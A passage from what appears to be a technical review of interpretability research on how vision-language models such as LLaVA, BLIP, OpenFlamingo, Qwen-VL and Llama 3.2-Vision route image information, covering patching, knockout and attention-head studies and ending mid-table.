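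The replacement happened before the first language layer, so the localisation comes from the vision encoder and the projector. It could carry over to Llama 3.2-Vision, whose image tokens also correspond to patches, but it is unlikely to carry over to Flamingo, where each of the 64 tokens draws on the whole image. Neither prediction seems to have been tested.

Neo et al. also blocked the last token's attention to the object's patches and their neighbours, on the same 100 pictures. The model kept 82% of its performance when they blocked it in layers 15 to 24, and 67% when they blocked it in every layer. The direct path therefore matters for these questions, as they concluded, but the model kept most of its performance without it, which narrows the disagreement with Zhang and colleagues, who found that most visual information passes through the question.

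### Reading image tokens as words

Neo et al. then applied the logit lens to the image tokens. In 170 pictures with large objects, they checked how many of the object's patches gave the correct class name as the top word. In the best layer for each picture, 23.7% did. That layer was on average 25.7 out of 33 (counting the input as one). The count is strict, because a patch that gives a more specific word counts as a miss. On a patterned sweater, for example, the patches gave "swe", "diam" and "cross". In Qwen2-VL-2B, which also concatenates, 6.5% of patches gave the class name, and the best layer was around 25 of 29.

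Some words read from a patch's internal representation don't reflect what the patch contains. In a picture of apples, numbers that might be a count appeared at background tokens. Replacing those tokens didn't change the model's description or the numbers, so the numbers seem to be a by-product of the language model's processing.

*Encoded but Unused* (2026) reports a similar progression for a plate, whose patches decode to "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onwards.

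LLaVA's image tokens may be meaningful from the start, rather than gradually translated into words. *LatentLens* (2026) compares an image token with the vectors of whole words in running text, instead of with the output matrix, and finds accurate matches at every layer. For a patch of a church tower, the logit lens gave some interpretable words at a late layer, while LatentLens gave phrases like "large tower with clocks" throughout. Depth may mainly change how closely the image tokens resemble the model's output format.

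### Why fixed image tokens have no such history

The image tokens of Llama 3.2-Vision can't be read layer by layer in this way, because they never enter the residual stream. Their vectors have the same dimension as the text vectors, so one could multiply them by the output matrix once. But training shapes them only to supply keys and values to the cross-attention layers, so there is little reason to expect a readable result. *LatentLens*'s comparison with text vectors might work better, but it would still give only one reading per token.

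The blocks of Llama's vision encoder do give a layer-by-layer history, but in a different vector format from the language model's.

The output of a cross-attention layer is easier to read, because the model adds it to the residual stream and the logit lens applies to it directly. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) did the equivalent in LLaVA-1.5 by decoding what single attention heads add. The outputs of most of the five most influential heads decoded to words related to the picture. According to the paper, this suggests that the image tokens had already been partly converted into text-like form. In Llama, the value matrices of each cross-attention layer would have to do any such conversion when the layer reads the image tokens, and decoding the layer's output would show whether they do.

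No published study appears to have tried this on Llama 3.2-Vision or applied any lens to its image tokens. Existing work on reading image tokens as words covers models that concatenate image and text tokens.

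## What single attention heads do in BLIP, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo

Most of the experiments so far blocked or skipped all the attention heads of a layer at once. Single heads may also do different things in the two designs. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, compared BLIP, a cross-attention model, with LLaVA-1.5-7B head by head. They concluded that BLIP's cross-attention heads connect words with regions of the image and that LLaVA's self-attention heads do not. Later studies found heads that do this in LLaVA and other concatenation models, so the conclusion about LLaVA looks wrong.

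### Corrupting an image with noise

Activation patching needs a run in which the model fails, so that the experimenter can test which restored state repairs the answer. Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, produced such failures in BLIP with random noise. They used colour questions from COCO-QA because BLIP answered 80% of them correctly, against 26% of the location questions and 3% of the counting questions. (BLIP tends to write numbers as digits, while the answer key has words.)

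They multiplied BLIP's 577 image vectors by noise from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 5. About 42% of draws from this distribution are negative, and many of the rest are several times larger than 1, so the result looks little like the encoding of any picture. Then they copied one state at a time, meaning one token after one layer, from the clean run into the noisy run and computed

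Γ = (p_patched − p_noisy) / (p_clean − p_noisy)

where p is the probability of the right answer. If "brown" has a probability of 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the noisy run and 0.5 after patching, Γ is 0.5, which means that the one state recovered half of the loss.

On average over 200 questions, only the final layer of the question encoder (layer 11, counting from zero) and layers 9 to 11 of the answer decoder had much effect. Palit and colleagues suggested that BLIP might process image and text independently until the end, or that its last layers might override earlier ones that also matter a little.

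The way BLIP attends to the image suggests a reason for the second interpretation. If the experimenter restores the token "color" after layer 4, that token attends to the noisy image again in layers 5 to 11, which can undo the repair. A vector restored after layer 11 goes straight to the decoder. Single-state patching would then have its largest effect at the last layer even if the token had collected the colour much earlier.

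Golovanevsky and colleagues patched BLIP using noise and a gentler kind of corruption. With noise, only the last feed-forward layers stood out, much as in the earlier study. With the gentler corruption, the middle layers mattered too. They attribute the difference to the noise, citing work on text models in which vectors unlike anything from training produced misleading patching results. They also favour the gentler method because it agrees with findings about middle layers in text models, but this is a weak argument, since BLIP could have differed from text models. A better argument is that pairs of photographs and pairs made with the image generator Stable Diffusion gave similar patterns.

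*Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) still uses noise, adding it to 500 COCO images and restoring single components from the clean run. Because it adds the noise before the vision encoder, the image tokens may stay closer to ordinary ones than BLIP's multiplied vectors did.

### Puppy against goat

The gentler corruption uses a semantic image pair, two ordinary pictures that differ mainly in one property. For example, one shows a puppy and the other a goat, both lying on grass, and the question offers both animals as answers. The experimenter runs the model on the goat picture, copies in one state from the puppy run, and measures how far the answer moves towards "puppy". The backgrounds also differ slightly, but Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that vision encoders are robust to such small changes.

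They built two-option questions from three collections of images.

| Dataset | What differs within a pair | BLIP correct | LLaVA correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVO-Probes | The subject, verb or object of a scene | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| MIT-States | The colour, shape or texture of an object | 44.6% | 67.8% |
| Facial Expressions | The emotion on a face | 66.1% | 79.3% |

Guessing between two options would give 50%. Several scores are lower because an answer counted only if it matched the key exactly, including capital letters and verb endings. For each dataset, the team used 500 questions that BLIP had answered correctly, half with the right option listed first. For SVO-Probes, this meant drawing from the one question in six that BLIP got right.

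To corrupt the text instead of the image, they replaced both answer options with wrong ones from another question. In either case, they measured the effect of a head by the scores (logits) of the two options:

effect = [s′(puppy) − s′(goat)] − [s*(puppy) − s*(goat)]

Here s* is a score in the corrupted run and s′ is the same score after patching. If the goat picture gives "puppy" a score of 2 and "goat" a score of 5, the difference ("puppy" minus "goat") is −3. If patching one head changes the scores to 3 and 4.5, the difference becomes −1.5, so the head has an effect of 1.5.

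Before turning to heads, they patched whole attention and feed-forward steps. In LLaVA, the token of the correct answer option mattered in earlier layers, and the "Assistant:" marker at the end of the prompt mattered in later ones. This fits the order Zhang and colleagues found on GQA, where information from the image first reaches an option's token and then moves to the last token.

Golovanevsky and colleagues patched single heads at the correct answer option in BLIP but at "Assistant:" in LLaVA. In LLaVA, no head had an average effect above 0.016 at the option, whereas some reached 0.4 at "Assistant:". Yet Zhang and colleagues found a substantial drop in LLaVA when they stopped the correct option from attending to the image. The two results are compatible if many heads each contribute a little, because Zhang and colleagues blocked every head in nine layers, while Golovanevsky and colleagues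 patched one head at a time.

### Three heads in BLIP and 21 in LLaVA

The team called a head universal if its effect was more than two standard deviations above the average in all three datasets. The table shows how many heads were universal under each kind of corruption.

| Heads that matter when the team corrupts | BLIP | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The image only | 1 (layer 5, head 3) | 12 |
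| The text only | 1 (layer 0, head 11) | 2 |
| Either one | 1 (layer 3, head 0) | 7 |

(The paper's appendix gives six rather than seven heads in the last group for LLaVA, and the label of one head differs between the text and the table.)

Golovanevsky and colleagues attribute BLIP's short list to its design, which they think fuses image and text so effectively that it needs few specialised heads. A simpler explanation is that BLIP has fewer heads to begin with. Its question encoder has 144 cross-attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers), while LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers). The lists contain 3 and 21 heads respectively, which is 2.1% of the total in both cases. A cut-off at two standard deviations selects a similar share of heads in any model with a roughly similar spread of effects, so the counts are weak evidence about the design.

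The team inferred what the heads do from their attention maps. In BLIP, head 0 in layer 3 attends from a noun to the patches that show the object, which the paper calls object detection. On faces, it links the word for an emotion with the mouth. On SVO-Probes and MIT-States, head 3 in layer 5 attends away from the named object and towards attention sinks, which the paper calls outliers. Head 11 in layer 0 suppresses outliers by spreading its attention evenly over the other patches, and head 3 in layer 5 does the same on faces.

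In LLaVA, all seven heads that mattered under both kinds of corruption suppress outliers. The claim that LLaVA's self-attention heads do not connect words with image regions depends on the heads' attention maps.

The comparison leaves out the 12 LLaVA heads that mattered only when the image changed. These heads are the most likely to detect objects, but the paper assigns them no function, although it does assign one to BLIP's image-only head. The paper also notes that attention maps are uncertain evidence of what a head does.

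The maps also start from different kinds of token. In BLIP, the token "puppy" names an object, so one can check whether a head attends to the matching patches. The "Assistant:" marker does not name an object, although by the middle layers it may represent the whole question. The appendix reports that LLaVA's heads did not link the option token to the right patches either, but no head had passed the threshold at that position.

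### How far BLIP represents cross-attention

Even if the findings about BLIP are right, they may not apply to Flamingo or Llama 3.2-Vision. BLIP is small and has no gates, and its self-attention heads were trained jointly with its cross-attention heads, so they could adapt to their output. Llama 3.2-Vision's self-attention heads were frozen, so each cross-attention layer has to produce updates that those heads can already use.

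Another difference is that BLIP's question encoder has no left-to-right restriction, so "puppy" can attend to every other word of the question, including later ones. The decoder then reads the vectors of all the question tokens. In LLaVA, an option can attend only to the text before it, and its information has to pass through the last token. Patching the same word in the two models therefore tests different things.

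The published attention maps for Llama 3.2-Vision don't show what single heads do, because *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* sums the weights over all heads in a layer. A head that attends to the object and another that attends mostly elsewhere would partly cancel out in such a map.

### LLaVA heads that carry image content

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) looked for the heads through which ten concatenation models from the LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2-VL families take in the image. Each model had to name the main object in a photograph in one word, without answer options. The paper used 200 photographs for which the model had answered correctly.

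The experimenters switched off a head's access to the image by replacing its image keys and values with averages over 100 other photographs. Unlike ordinary knockout, this did not push the head's attention onto the text, though the head could still attend to it. Switching off one head at a time had little effect. In 80% of cases, no single head of LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's score, probably because other heads compensated.

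They therefore switched off a random 75% of the heads, repeated this 10,000 times for each picture, and fitted a linear regression:

predicted score = b + Σₙ θₙ xₙ

Here xₙ is 1 if head n can read the image and 0 if it can't. The scale runs from 0 (no head reads the image) to 1 (all of them do), so a head with θ = 0.1 adds a tenth of the full effect of the image. This sum explained between 77% (InternVL2.5-8B) and 92% (InternVL2.5-1B) of the variance in the scores, with 82% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

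The important heads were mostly in the middle to late layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, head 22 of layer 15 was among the five most important for pictures of a dog and a doughnut. Applying the logit lens to its output gave "dog" for the dog and several words, including "bread", for the doughnut. Head 29 of layer 14 was in the top five for the dog, the doughnut and a boat. Pictures of the same kind of object tended to use similar heads, and rewording the question in nine ways hardly changed the pattern.

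These heads carry image content, so their role is not limited to suppressing outliers. None of them is on the earlier study's list for LLaVA, although the 12 image-only heads in that study are also in layers 14 to 20. The tasks and interventions differ. Patching a LLaVA head restores its entire output, including what it copied from the text, whereas the regression counts only what the head took from the image.

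The paper also found no clear relation between a head's importance and how strongly it attends to the image. Some early heads in LLaVA attend strongly to the image but contribute almost nothing, which is another reason to distrust roles assigned to heads from their attention maps.

The same heads mostly carry image information to the end of the prompt. When only the tokens of the "ASSISTANT:" marker could attend to the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 97.7% of the score that its most important heads produce together, and the ten models kept between 82% and 99%. The words of the question received almost no image information. On GQA, Zhang and colleagues found that image information travels through the question instead. The difference probably comes from the task, because "What is the main object in the image?" contains no options for image information to mark and names no object to look up.

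### Heads that find the described object

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, tested directly whether heads in concatenation models locate objects. They gave ten models object descriptions from RefCOCO, a benchmark for finding a described object in a picture, and examined the attention from the last word of each description to the image.

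They chose heads by two criteria. First, a head had to put enough of its attention on the image, at least 24% in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Second, the attention had to form a compact region. To measure this, they marked every patch with above-average attention, grouped neighbouring marked patches into blobs, and computed the spatial entropy

H = −Σᵢ Pᵢ log Pᵢ

where Pᵢ is the share of marked patches in blob i. One blob gives H = 0, and four equal blobs give about 1.39. Neither criterion uses the right location. Even so, heads that often ranked among the ten most compact also tended to overlap more with the described object.

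In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kang and colleagues' top two heads were heads 24 and 13 of layer 14. Adding up the attention maps of three heads and drawing a box around the result scored 86.5 on the RefCOCO validation set. Shikra-7B, which was fine-tuned for such tasks, scored 87.0, and the best earlier method that needed no training scored 65.0. Golovanevsky and colleagues saw no heads that connect words with objects in the same model, but their search started from heads that changed the answer, while Kang and colleagues started from heads that attend to compact regions. The RefCOCO result therefore shows that LLaVA has such heads, but not that it needs them to answer questions.

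Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, have causal evidence for another concatenation model, Qwen3-VL-8B. They asked the model about each panel of six-panel comic strips in turn and scored each head by the share of the last token's attention that fell on the right panel:

gaze score = (1/6) Σₖ Aₖₖ

Here Aₖₖ is the attention on panel k when the question is about panel k. The 100 highest-scoring heads out of 1,152 lie mostly in layers 20 to 28. When these heads were forced to attend to one chosen panel and the question named no panel, the answer described the chosen panel in 83.1% of 3,000 trials, against 16.7% by chance. Forcing 100 random heads did not redirect the answer, and forcing all 1,152 produced nonsense. Heads chosen with the criteria of Kang and colleagues did better than chance but worse than the gaze heads.

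So self-attention heads in a concatenation model can determine which region the answer describes. It is less certain that LLaVA has heads with this much influence, because Gandikota and Bau found no comparable set of heads in some model families with frozen vision encoders, and LLaVA-1.5's encoder is frozen.

A cross-attention counterpart would be easy to look for because the same score applies to any head that attends to the image. In Llama 3.2-Vision 11B, the candidates would all be in the eight cross-attention layers.

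### Heads for relations in OpenFlamingo and Qwen3-VL

OpenFlamingo is an open reproduction of Flamingo. Its 4-billion-parameter version has a cross-attention layer at every second language layer and is the only gated cross-attention model among these head-level studies. In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) compared it with Qwen3-VL-4B on relations such as "above", "left of" and "riding".

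The models saw four example pictures, each with a pair of object names in the same relation, e.g. "Q: apple. A: clock." where the clock is above the apple. For a fifth picture, the model got one name and had to supply the other. Nothing in the prompt stated the relation. A function vector is an attempt to capture it from the model's internal states, in four steps:

1. For each head, average its output at the last token over many prompts with the same relation.
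2. Run the model on prompts with muddled examples, replace one head's output with that average, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Take the ten heads with the largest rise and add up their averages, which gives the function vector.
4. Add this vector to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt with no examples.

The most influential heads were in the middle layers of both models. On synthetic images, adding the vector worked best around layer 19. Using 6 to 12 heads gave the best accuracy, and using more weakened the effect. Fu and colleagues also tuned the vectors on examples while keeping the models' weights frozen. The table gives accuracy on synthetic images with objects absent from the training data.

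| Model | Four examples in the prompt | Function vector, no examples | Tuned function vector, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-4B | 9.4% | 11% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 21.3% | 23.3% | 72.2% |

They also combined the vectors for simple relations to represent new relations, such as "above left". With one example used to set the mixture, the combined vector scored 16.8% in OpenFlamingo and 45.1% in Qwen3-VL, compared with 8.1% and 28.7% when the models were given four examples in the prompt.

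Each synthetic picture contains six objects, and the question names one of them. Picking one of the other five at random would give 20% accuracy, and all of OpenFlamingo's scores on these pictures are below that. The vectors improved its accuracy, but perhaps only by making it more likely to name an object that is in the picture.

In OpenFlamingo, the vectors for any two of the four basic relations have a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, so those for "above" and "below" point in almost the same direction. In Qwen3-VL, the similarity between "above" and "below" is 0.01. Fu and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.38 between the two models' patterns of similarity, but four relations give only six pairs, too few for the correlation to mean much.

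The paper does not specify whether the ten OpenFlamingo heads are in self-attention or cross-attention layers, and refers only to layers within the language module. Self-attention seems more likely. The method comes from text-only models, which have only self-attention. The last token also has to get the relation from the examples, and Flamingo's mask prevents a cross-attention head at that token from attending to the four example pictures. A self-attention head can get the relation from the words that follow them.

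If so, the mechanism that carries over between the designs belongs to the language model, and the result would not show which OpenFlamingo heads retrieve information about objects from the image, or whether any of them resembles BLIP's head 0 in layer 3.

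## Where models that all concatenate keep the image

*FG-TRACER* included two concatenation models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, which differed in where fusion starts. Four other studies cover more than a dozen models that concatenate, and these vary widely. For example, blocking attention to a single token ruins the captions in one model but changes nothing in another. Any difference between LLaVA and Llama 3.2-Vision has to be judged against this variation.

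### One token that carries the picture

*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups of concatenation models. Meta's Chameleon and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's Emu3 were trained from scratch on text and images together and can generate both. LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U each started from a language model already trained on text.

All of these models place an end-of-image token between the image and the text after it. The team blocked that text from attending either to this token or to all the image tokens before it. They scored captions for 2,000 COCO photographs with CIDEr, which measures overlap with human-written captions.

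| Model | Intact | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Chameleon-34B | 0.47 | 0.01 | not reported |
| Emu3-8B | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Janus-1.3B | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| VILA-U-7B | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

Chameleon-7B and Emu3 lost less when the text could not attend to any of the image tokens than when it could not attend to the single end-of-image token that follows them. When the image tokens are blocked, the end-of-image token can still attend to the picture, and the text can still attend to that token. In the other four models, the captions hardly depend on the end-of-image token, although Janus's and, to a lesser degree, Pixtral's do carry information about the picture.

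Serra and colleagues also replaced the token's state, one layer at a time, with its state from a photograph of a different animal. At the layers where this had the most effect, Chameleon gave the other animal the higher probability in about 90% of cases, and Emu3 in about 75%. LLaVA-OneVision's answers did not change.

Choosing the most important token by attention weight would have picked the wrong one. In Chameleon-7B's middle and late layers, 66% to 86% of the attention from text to the image goes to the last image token, but blocking that token lowered the caption score only to 0.32.

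The evidence is weaker for questions than for captions. On VQAv2, blocking the end-of-image token lowered Emu3's score from 0.57 to 0.48, and blocking the image tokens lowered it further, to 0.42. The paper's summary, that the end-of-image token matters more than all the image tokens in both Chameleon and Emu3, therefore does not hold on this benchmark. Even 0.42 may be close to guessing without the image, because Pixtral and VILA-U still scored 0.37 and 0.39 with their image tokens blocked. LLaVA-OneVision and Janus scored 0.00 under the same block, which probably disrupted more than vision, because a model that couldn't see the image would still get some yes/no questions right.

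### What produces the gate

Since all these models concatenate, concatenation can't explain why only some of them have a gate. Serra and colleagues suggest three causes that work together: training from scratch on both kinds of data, a training objective that includes generating images, and an image encoder that records local appearance rather than meaning. Janus and VILA-U also generate images but have no gate, so training a model to generate images isn't enough by itself. The experiments can't separate the other two causes, because Chameleon and Emu3 share both.

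The three causes might all keep the image and text vectors apart. In Chameleon, they stay nearly at right angles in every layer, with a median cosine similarity below 0.10. In LLaVA-OneVision, the similarity rises from 0.2 to 0.5 in the late layers.

A short round of training removed most of the gate. The team fine-tuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 examples while blocking the text's attention to the end-of-image token. Afterwards, the models scored close to normal with the token blocked. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples left the gate in place. The architecture was the same in both cases, so the route visual information takes depends heavily on training.

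### What the words of the prompt store

In LLaVA-type models, the words of the prompt can also hold a summary of the picture. Kaduri et al. asked InternVL2-76B to "describe the image" for 80 COCO photographs and blocked different attention paths. Another language model then listed the objects in the normal and the altered description, and the team computed

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

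In their example, a portrait of an old man in a kitchen, the altered description kept three objects, lost six and invented three, which gives a precision of 3/6, a recall of 3/9 and an F1 of 0.4. Even a barely disturbed model scores only about 0.8, because the judge matches objects inconsistently.

When the generated words could not attend to the image tokens in any layer, F1 averaged 0.4, about half of that practical maximum. The descriptions kept the gist but lost details. For example, a Marine holding a smartphone was described as a person in sunglasses, without the phone, and his white cap was described as black. Letting the generated words attend to the image tokens only in layers 20 to 40 restored F1 to at least 0.75.

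F1 fell to zero when the generated words could read the image but the prompt tokens could not. Kaduri et al. take this as proof that the summary is essential. But most of the sample outputs are apologies, such as a reply that the model has no access to visual content. The prompt tokens may be needed mainly to establish that there is an image, which requires much less information than a summary of it.

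Follow-up questions show how little information the summary holds. The team kept the internal states of the tokens in "describe the image" and used them to answer yes/no questions from MME, a benchmark where guessing scores 50%.

| What the model could use | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole image | 84.8% |
| Prompt tokens and the 5% of image tokens with the most attention | 81.5% |
| Prompt tokens only | 61.0% |

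With the prompt tokens only, accuracy was 73.5% on scene type but 46.7% on both counting and colour. The prompt "Describe the image" does not require the model to count anything. The tokens of a question like "How many chairs are there?" would presumably contain a different summary of the image.

### What decides which route a model takes

Earlier studies disagreed about whether the last token gets visual information directly from the image or through the question. Salazar and colleagues found both routes in one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and identified some of the conditions that determine which one it uses.

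They paired two pictures that have different answers to the same question. While the model processed the first picture, they replaced the states of all question tokens, in every layer, with those from the second. The image tokens then supported the first picture's answer, and the question tokens supported the second's. The table shows how often the model's answer followed the question tokens.

| Task | Drawings of simple shapes | Photographs |
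|---|---|---|
| Name the object | 0% | 3% |
| Say where one object is relative to another | 98% | 91% |
| Say where an object is in the picture | 0% | 90% |

So the route depends on the task and, for the position of a single object, also on the kind of picture. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a cluttered photograph the model first has to find the object. Listing the possible answers in the prompt also shifted object naming towards the route through the question, although accuracy hardly changed. Rewording a question without changing its answer format did not switch the route.

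This accounts for much of the earlier disagreement. Most of Zhang and colleagues' GQA questions contained answer options, and they found that image information reached the answer through the question tokens. Neo et al. asked open questions about objects and found that the information came directly from the image tokens.

Blocking one route can also make a model switch to the other. Qwen normally names objects by direct reading, in which the last token attends to the image. Yet blocking that attention left its accuracy unchanged on shapes and raised it by 1.4 points on photographs. When given an image of random noise together with question-token states from the real photograph, Qwen still named the object correctly in 82% of cases. The question tokens therefore hold a usable copy of the object information, which the model does not use when the image is available. The knockout result alone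 would have suggested that direct reading plays no part.

Not every concatenation model has such a backup. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, blocking the question's access to the image cut accuracy on naming shapes from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image. The same block did not reduce accuracy in Qwen3-VL-4B or InternVL3.5-4B. Yet patching had suggested that LLaVA also names objects by reading the image directly. Either LLaVA's question tokens help the last token find the right patches, or the block damaged the processing of the question.

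The same doubt applies to the knockout results for Llama 3.2-Vision. A small drop after blocking direct reading may mean that the question tokens supplied the answer instead.

### Early fusion and a late return to the image

Song and colleagues set the image tokens' vectors to zero at one layer at a time in seven models and measured accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks. In all seven, this caused sharp losses at certain early layers and made little difference from about layer 18 to 20 onward. When they made Qwen2.5-VL answer from an intermediate layer, accuracy was almost zero before layer 18 and rose after it. This result has the same limitation as the logit lens, so it is weaker evidence about fusion.

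In LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, InstructBLIP and VIP-LLaVA, accuracy dropped again at a deep layer such as 29. Song and colleagues call this a review of the image before the model answers. Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL showed no such drop. *FG-TRACER* found the opposite pattern, in which late direct reading of the image was strong in Qwen and faded in LLaVA's captions.

Another reason to doubt the review is that two studies, one by Palacios and colleagues and one by Liu, Wu and colleagues, found that LLaVA-1.5-7B does well without attending to the image in its last layers.

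The intervention is also ambiguous. If the zeros remain in the residual stream, zeroing at layer 25 also removes the image from layer 29. In that case, if zeroing at layer 29 hurts performance but zeroing at layer 25 doesn't, missing visual information at layer 29 can't be the cause. The drop might instead come from hundreds of zero vectors suddenly appearing, which did not happen in training. If the team restored the vectors after each layer, their reading is more plausible. Replacing the tokens with averages over other images would remove most of this doubt.

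### The same routes under cross-attention

None of these four studies tested a model like Llama 3.2-Vision. They mainly help the comparison by showing how unusual a cross-attention result would have to be before the cross-attention design became its most likely cause. Llama's fusion in *FG-TRACER* is not unusual enough, because both its starting point and its single stage fell within the range of the concatenation models.

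The design does cause one difference, because only text positions in a cross-attention model can store what the model has read from the image. In Llama 3.2-Vision, these are the image marker, the words of the prompt and the tokens of the chat template. A gate like Chameleon's would have to be one of them, and the marker is an obvious candidate. Böhle and colleagues' gist tokens are designed to do the same job. Blocking attention from later text to the marker in the self-attention layers would show whether Llama depends on it.

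Llama would also allow a cleaner version of the pathways experiment, one that doesn't require copying internal states between runs. Its cross-attention mask controls which image each text token can attend to, so an experimenter could give the question tokens one image and the last token another, then see which image the answer reflects. Switching off cross-attention only for the generated words would test whether the prompt tokens hold a good enough summary of the image for Llama to describe it.

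### Earlier pictures in OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS

Prompts with worked examples provide some evidence about what text positions can store. Such a prompt shows several pictures, each with a caption or a question and answer, before the final picture, which the model must caption or answer a question about. Because Flamingo lets each text token cross-attend only to the most recent picture before it, the example pictures can affect the output only through the text that follows them.

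In *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2023) tested OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS, two open reproductions of Flamingo with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Removing the example pictures or replacing them with blank ones hardly changed the scores on three question-answering benchmarks and COCO captions. Removing the final picture cut question-answering scores by up to half and caption scores nearly to zero. Replacing the example answers with random words reduced performance almost to zero.

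They also masked the example pictures inside the model and compared its last-layer states with those from a normal run. The cosine similarity was about 90%, but much lower when they removed the final picture instead.

Chen and colleagues attribute the weak influence of the example pictures to the cross-attention mask, since self-attention alone may not carry visual information forward well from earlier text. But they report similar patterns for Qwen-VL, which has no such mask. A simpler explanation is that the examples' text already shows what kind of answer to give, so the pictures add little even if the model can use them.

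*What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* (Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues, 2024) supports this. In its experiments, IDEFICS-9B received 16 examples with the pictures either removed or shuffled.

- On visual questions, this cost only 1.2 to 1.5 points.
- On captioning, examples without pictures raised the score by 31 points over no examples, and the pictures added another 20.
- On classification, examples without pictures raised accuracy by only 0.47 points, so nearly all the benefit depended on the pictures.

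A classification example contains only a picture and a label of one or two words. For the picture to help, the label's tokens must take in information from it through cross-attention and pass that information on through self-attention. Earlier pictures can therefore influence a Flamingo-type model through text. The captioning result need not conflict with that of Chen and colleagues, who measured a CIDEr score of about 104 for IDEFICS-9B with 16 random examples. If the scales match, a loss of 20 points would still leave about 80% of that score.

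These experiments don't show how much detail a text position can hold. IDEFICS might learn from the examples only that each text names the object in its picture, which doesn't require storing what the object looked like. The relation task by Fu and colleagues is harder because only the example pictures show which relation to apply. OpenFlamingo-4B did badly on it, but so did Qwen3-VL-4B, whose last token can attend to every example picture. The mask is therefore at most part of the difficulty.

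## Training and converting models to isolate the design

Researchers can isolate the effect of the design more cleanly by training two models that differ only in how the image enters, or by changing that one part of an existing model. Comparing finished models such as LLaVA and Llama 3.2-Vision cannot isolate it, because too much else differs between them.

In 2024, Hugging Face and NVIDIA both compared the two designs. Hugging Face's first IDEFICS model used cross-attention, as Flamingo did, but concatenation scored higher in tests its developers ran while building Idefics2. NVIDIA trained models of both kinds for its NVLM family and also proposed a hybrid. Both projects compared benchmark scores but did not examine how information flows inside the models. In December 2025, Böhle and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer training data and found a much smaller gap than earlier work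 had suggested.

### One text model trained both ways

Böhle and colleagues started from Helium1-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model trained only on text. They trained one version that concatenates and several with cross-attention, each for 40,000 steps on the same public images and questions. In every version, they used the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL and fine-tuned its last four layers together with the language model. The new cross-attention layers started as copies of the self-attention layers. The only difference in procedure was that the team halved the length of the training sequences for concatenation, which needs more memory, and processed twice as many per step.

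They also converted an already trained concatenation model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They froze its language layers, removed the image tokens from the text sequence, and trained only new cross-attention layers and the last four blocks of the vision encoder, for 25,000 steps. The table gives the scores of both pairs. OCRBench and MME scores are point totals, and the other benchmarks are scored from 0 to 100.

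| Benchmark | Helium, concatenation | Helium, cross-attention | Qwen, original | Qwen, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA (charts) | 80.0 | 75.9 | 83.1 | 80.3 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 87.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 87.0 |
| InfographicVQA | 55.3 | 51.8 | 75.1 | 57.4 |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 745 | 722 | 796 | 783 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 74.4 | 73.8 | 79.6 | 76.3 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 59.6 | 58.0 | 60.4 | 61.3 |
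| AI2D (science diagrams) | 64.6 | 66.2 | 79.6 | 74.0 |
| GQA (photographs) | 54.0 | 54.3 | 61.0 | 59.0 |
| MME (yes/no questions) | 1676 | 1731 | 2224 | 1910 |

With Helium, cross-attention scored 1.5% lower on average. It lost the most on charts and infographics and was slightly ahead on diagrams, GQA and MME. The paper reports one score per model and doesn't show how scores vary across repeated runs, so a gap of about a point could be chance. The infographic gap is probably real, because it was 3 to 6 points at all four image sizes tested.

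Earlier cross-attention models performed poorly more because of their training than because of their design. mPLUG-Owl3, a cross-attention model with 8 billion parameters, scored 59.2 on ChartQA and 55.9 on DocVQA, while the much smaller Helium model scored 75.9 and 85.8.

The converted Qwen lost 6.8% on average and nearly 18 points on InfographicVQA, about five times the Helium gap. But this pair differs in more than the design, because the new layers had 16 hours of training on public data, while Alibaba trained the original model with its own data and recipe. The frozen language layers also could not adapt to the new layers. The Helium pair is therefore the better test of the design, while the converted Qwen is closer to Llama 3.2-Vision, whose language layers Meta also kept frozen.

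### Changing one difference at a time

Böhle and colleagues also removed the five differences between the designs one at a time.

| Difference | Change to the cross-attention model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Extra parameters | Cross-attention uses the query, key, value and output matrices of self-attention | Slightly lower scores |
| Separate softmax | Nearby text tokens join the image tokens as keys and values, with position encoding | Same average, slightly better on general questions |
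| Extra layers | Cross-attention replaces every second self-attention layer | Average falls from 68.1 to 66.4 |
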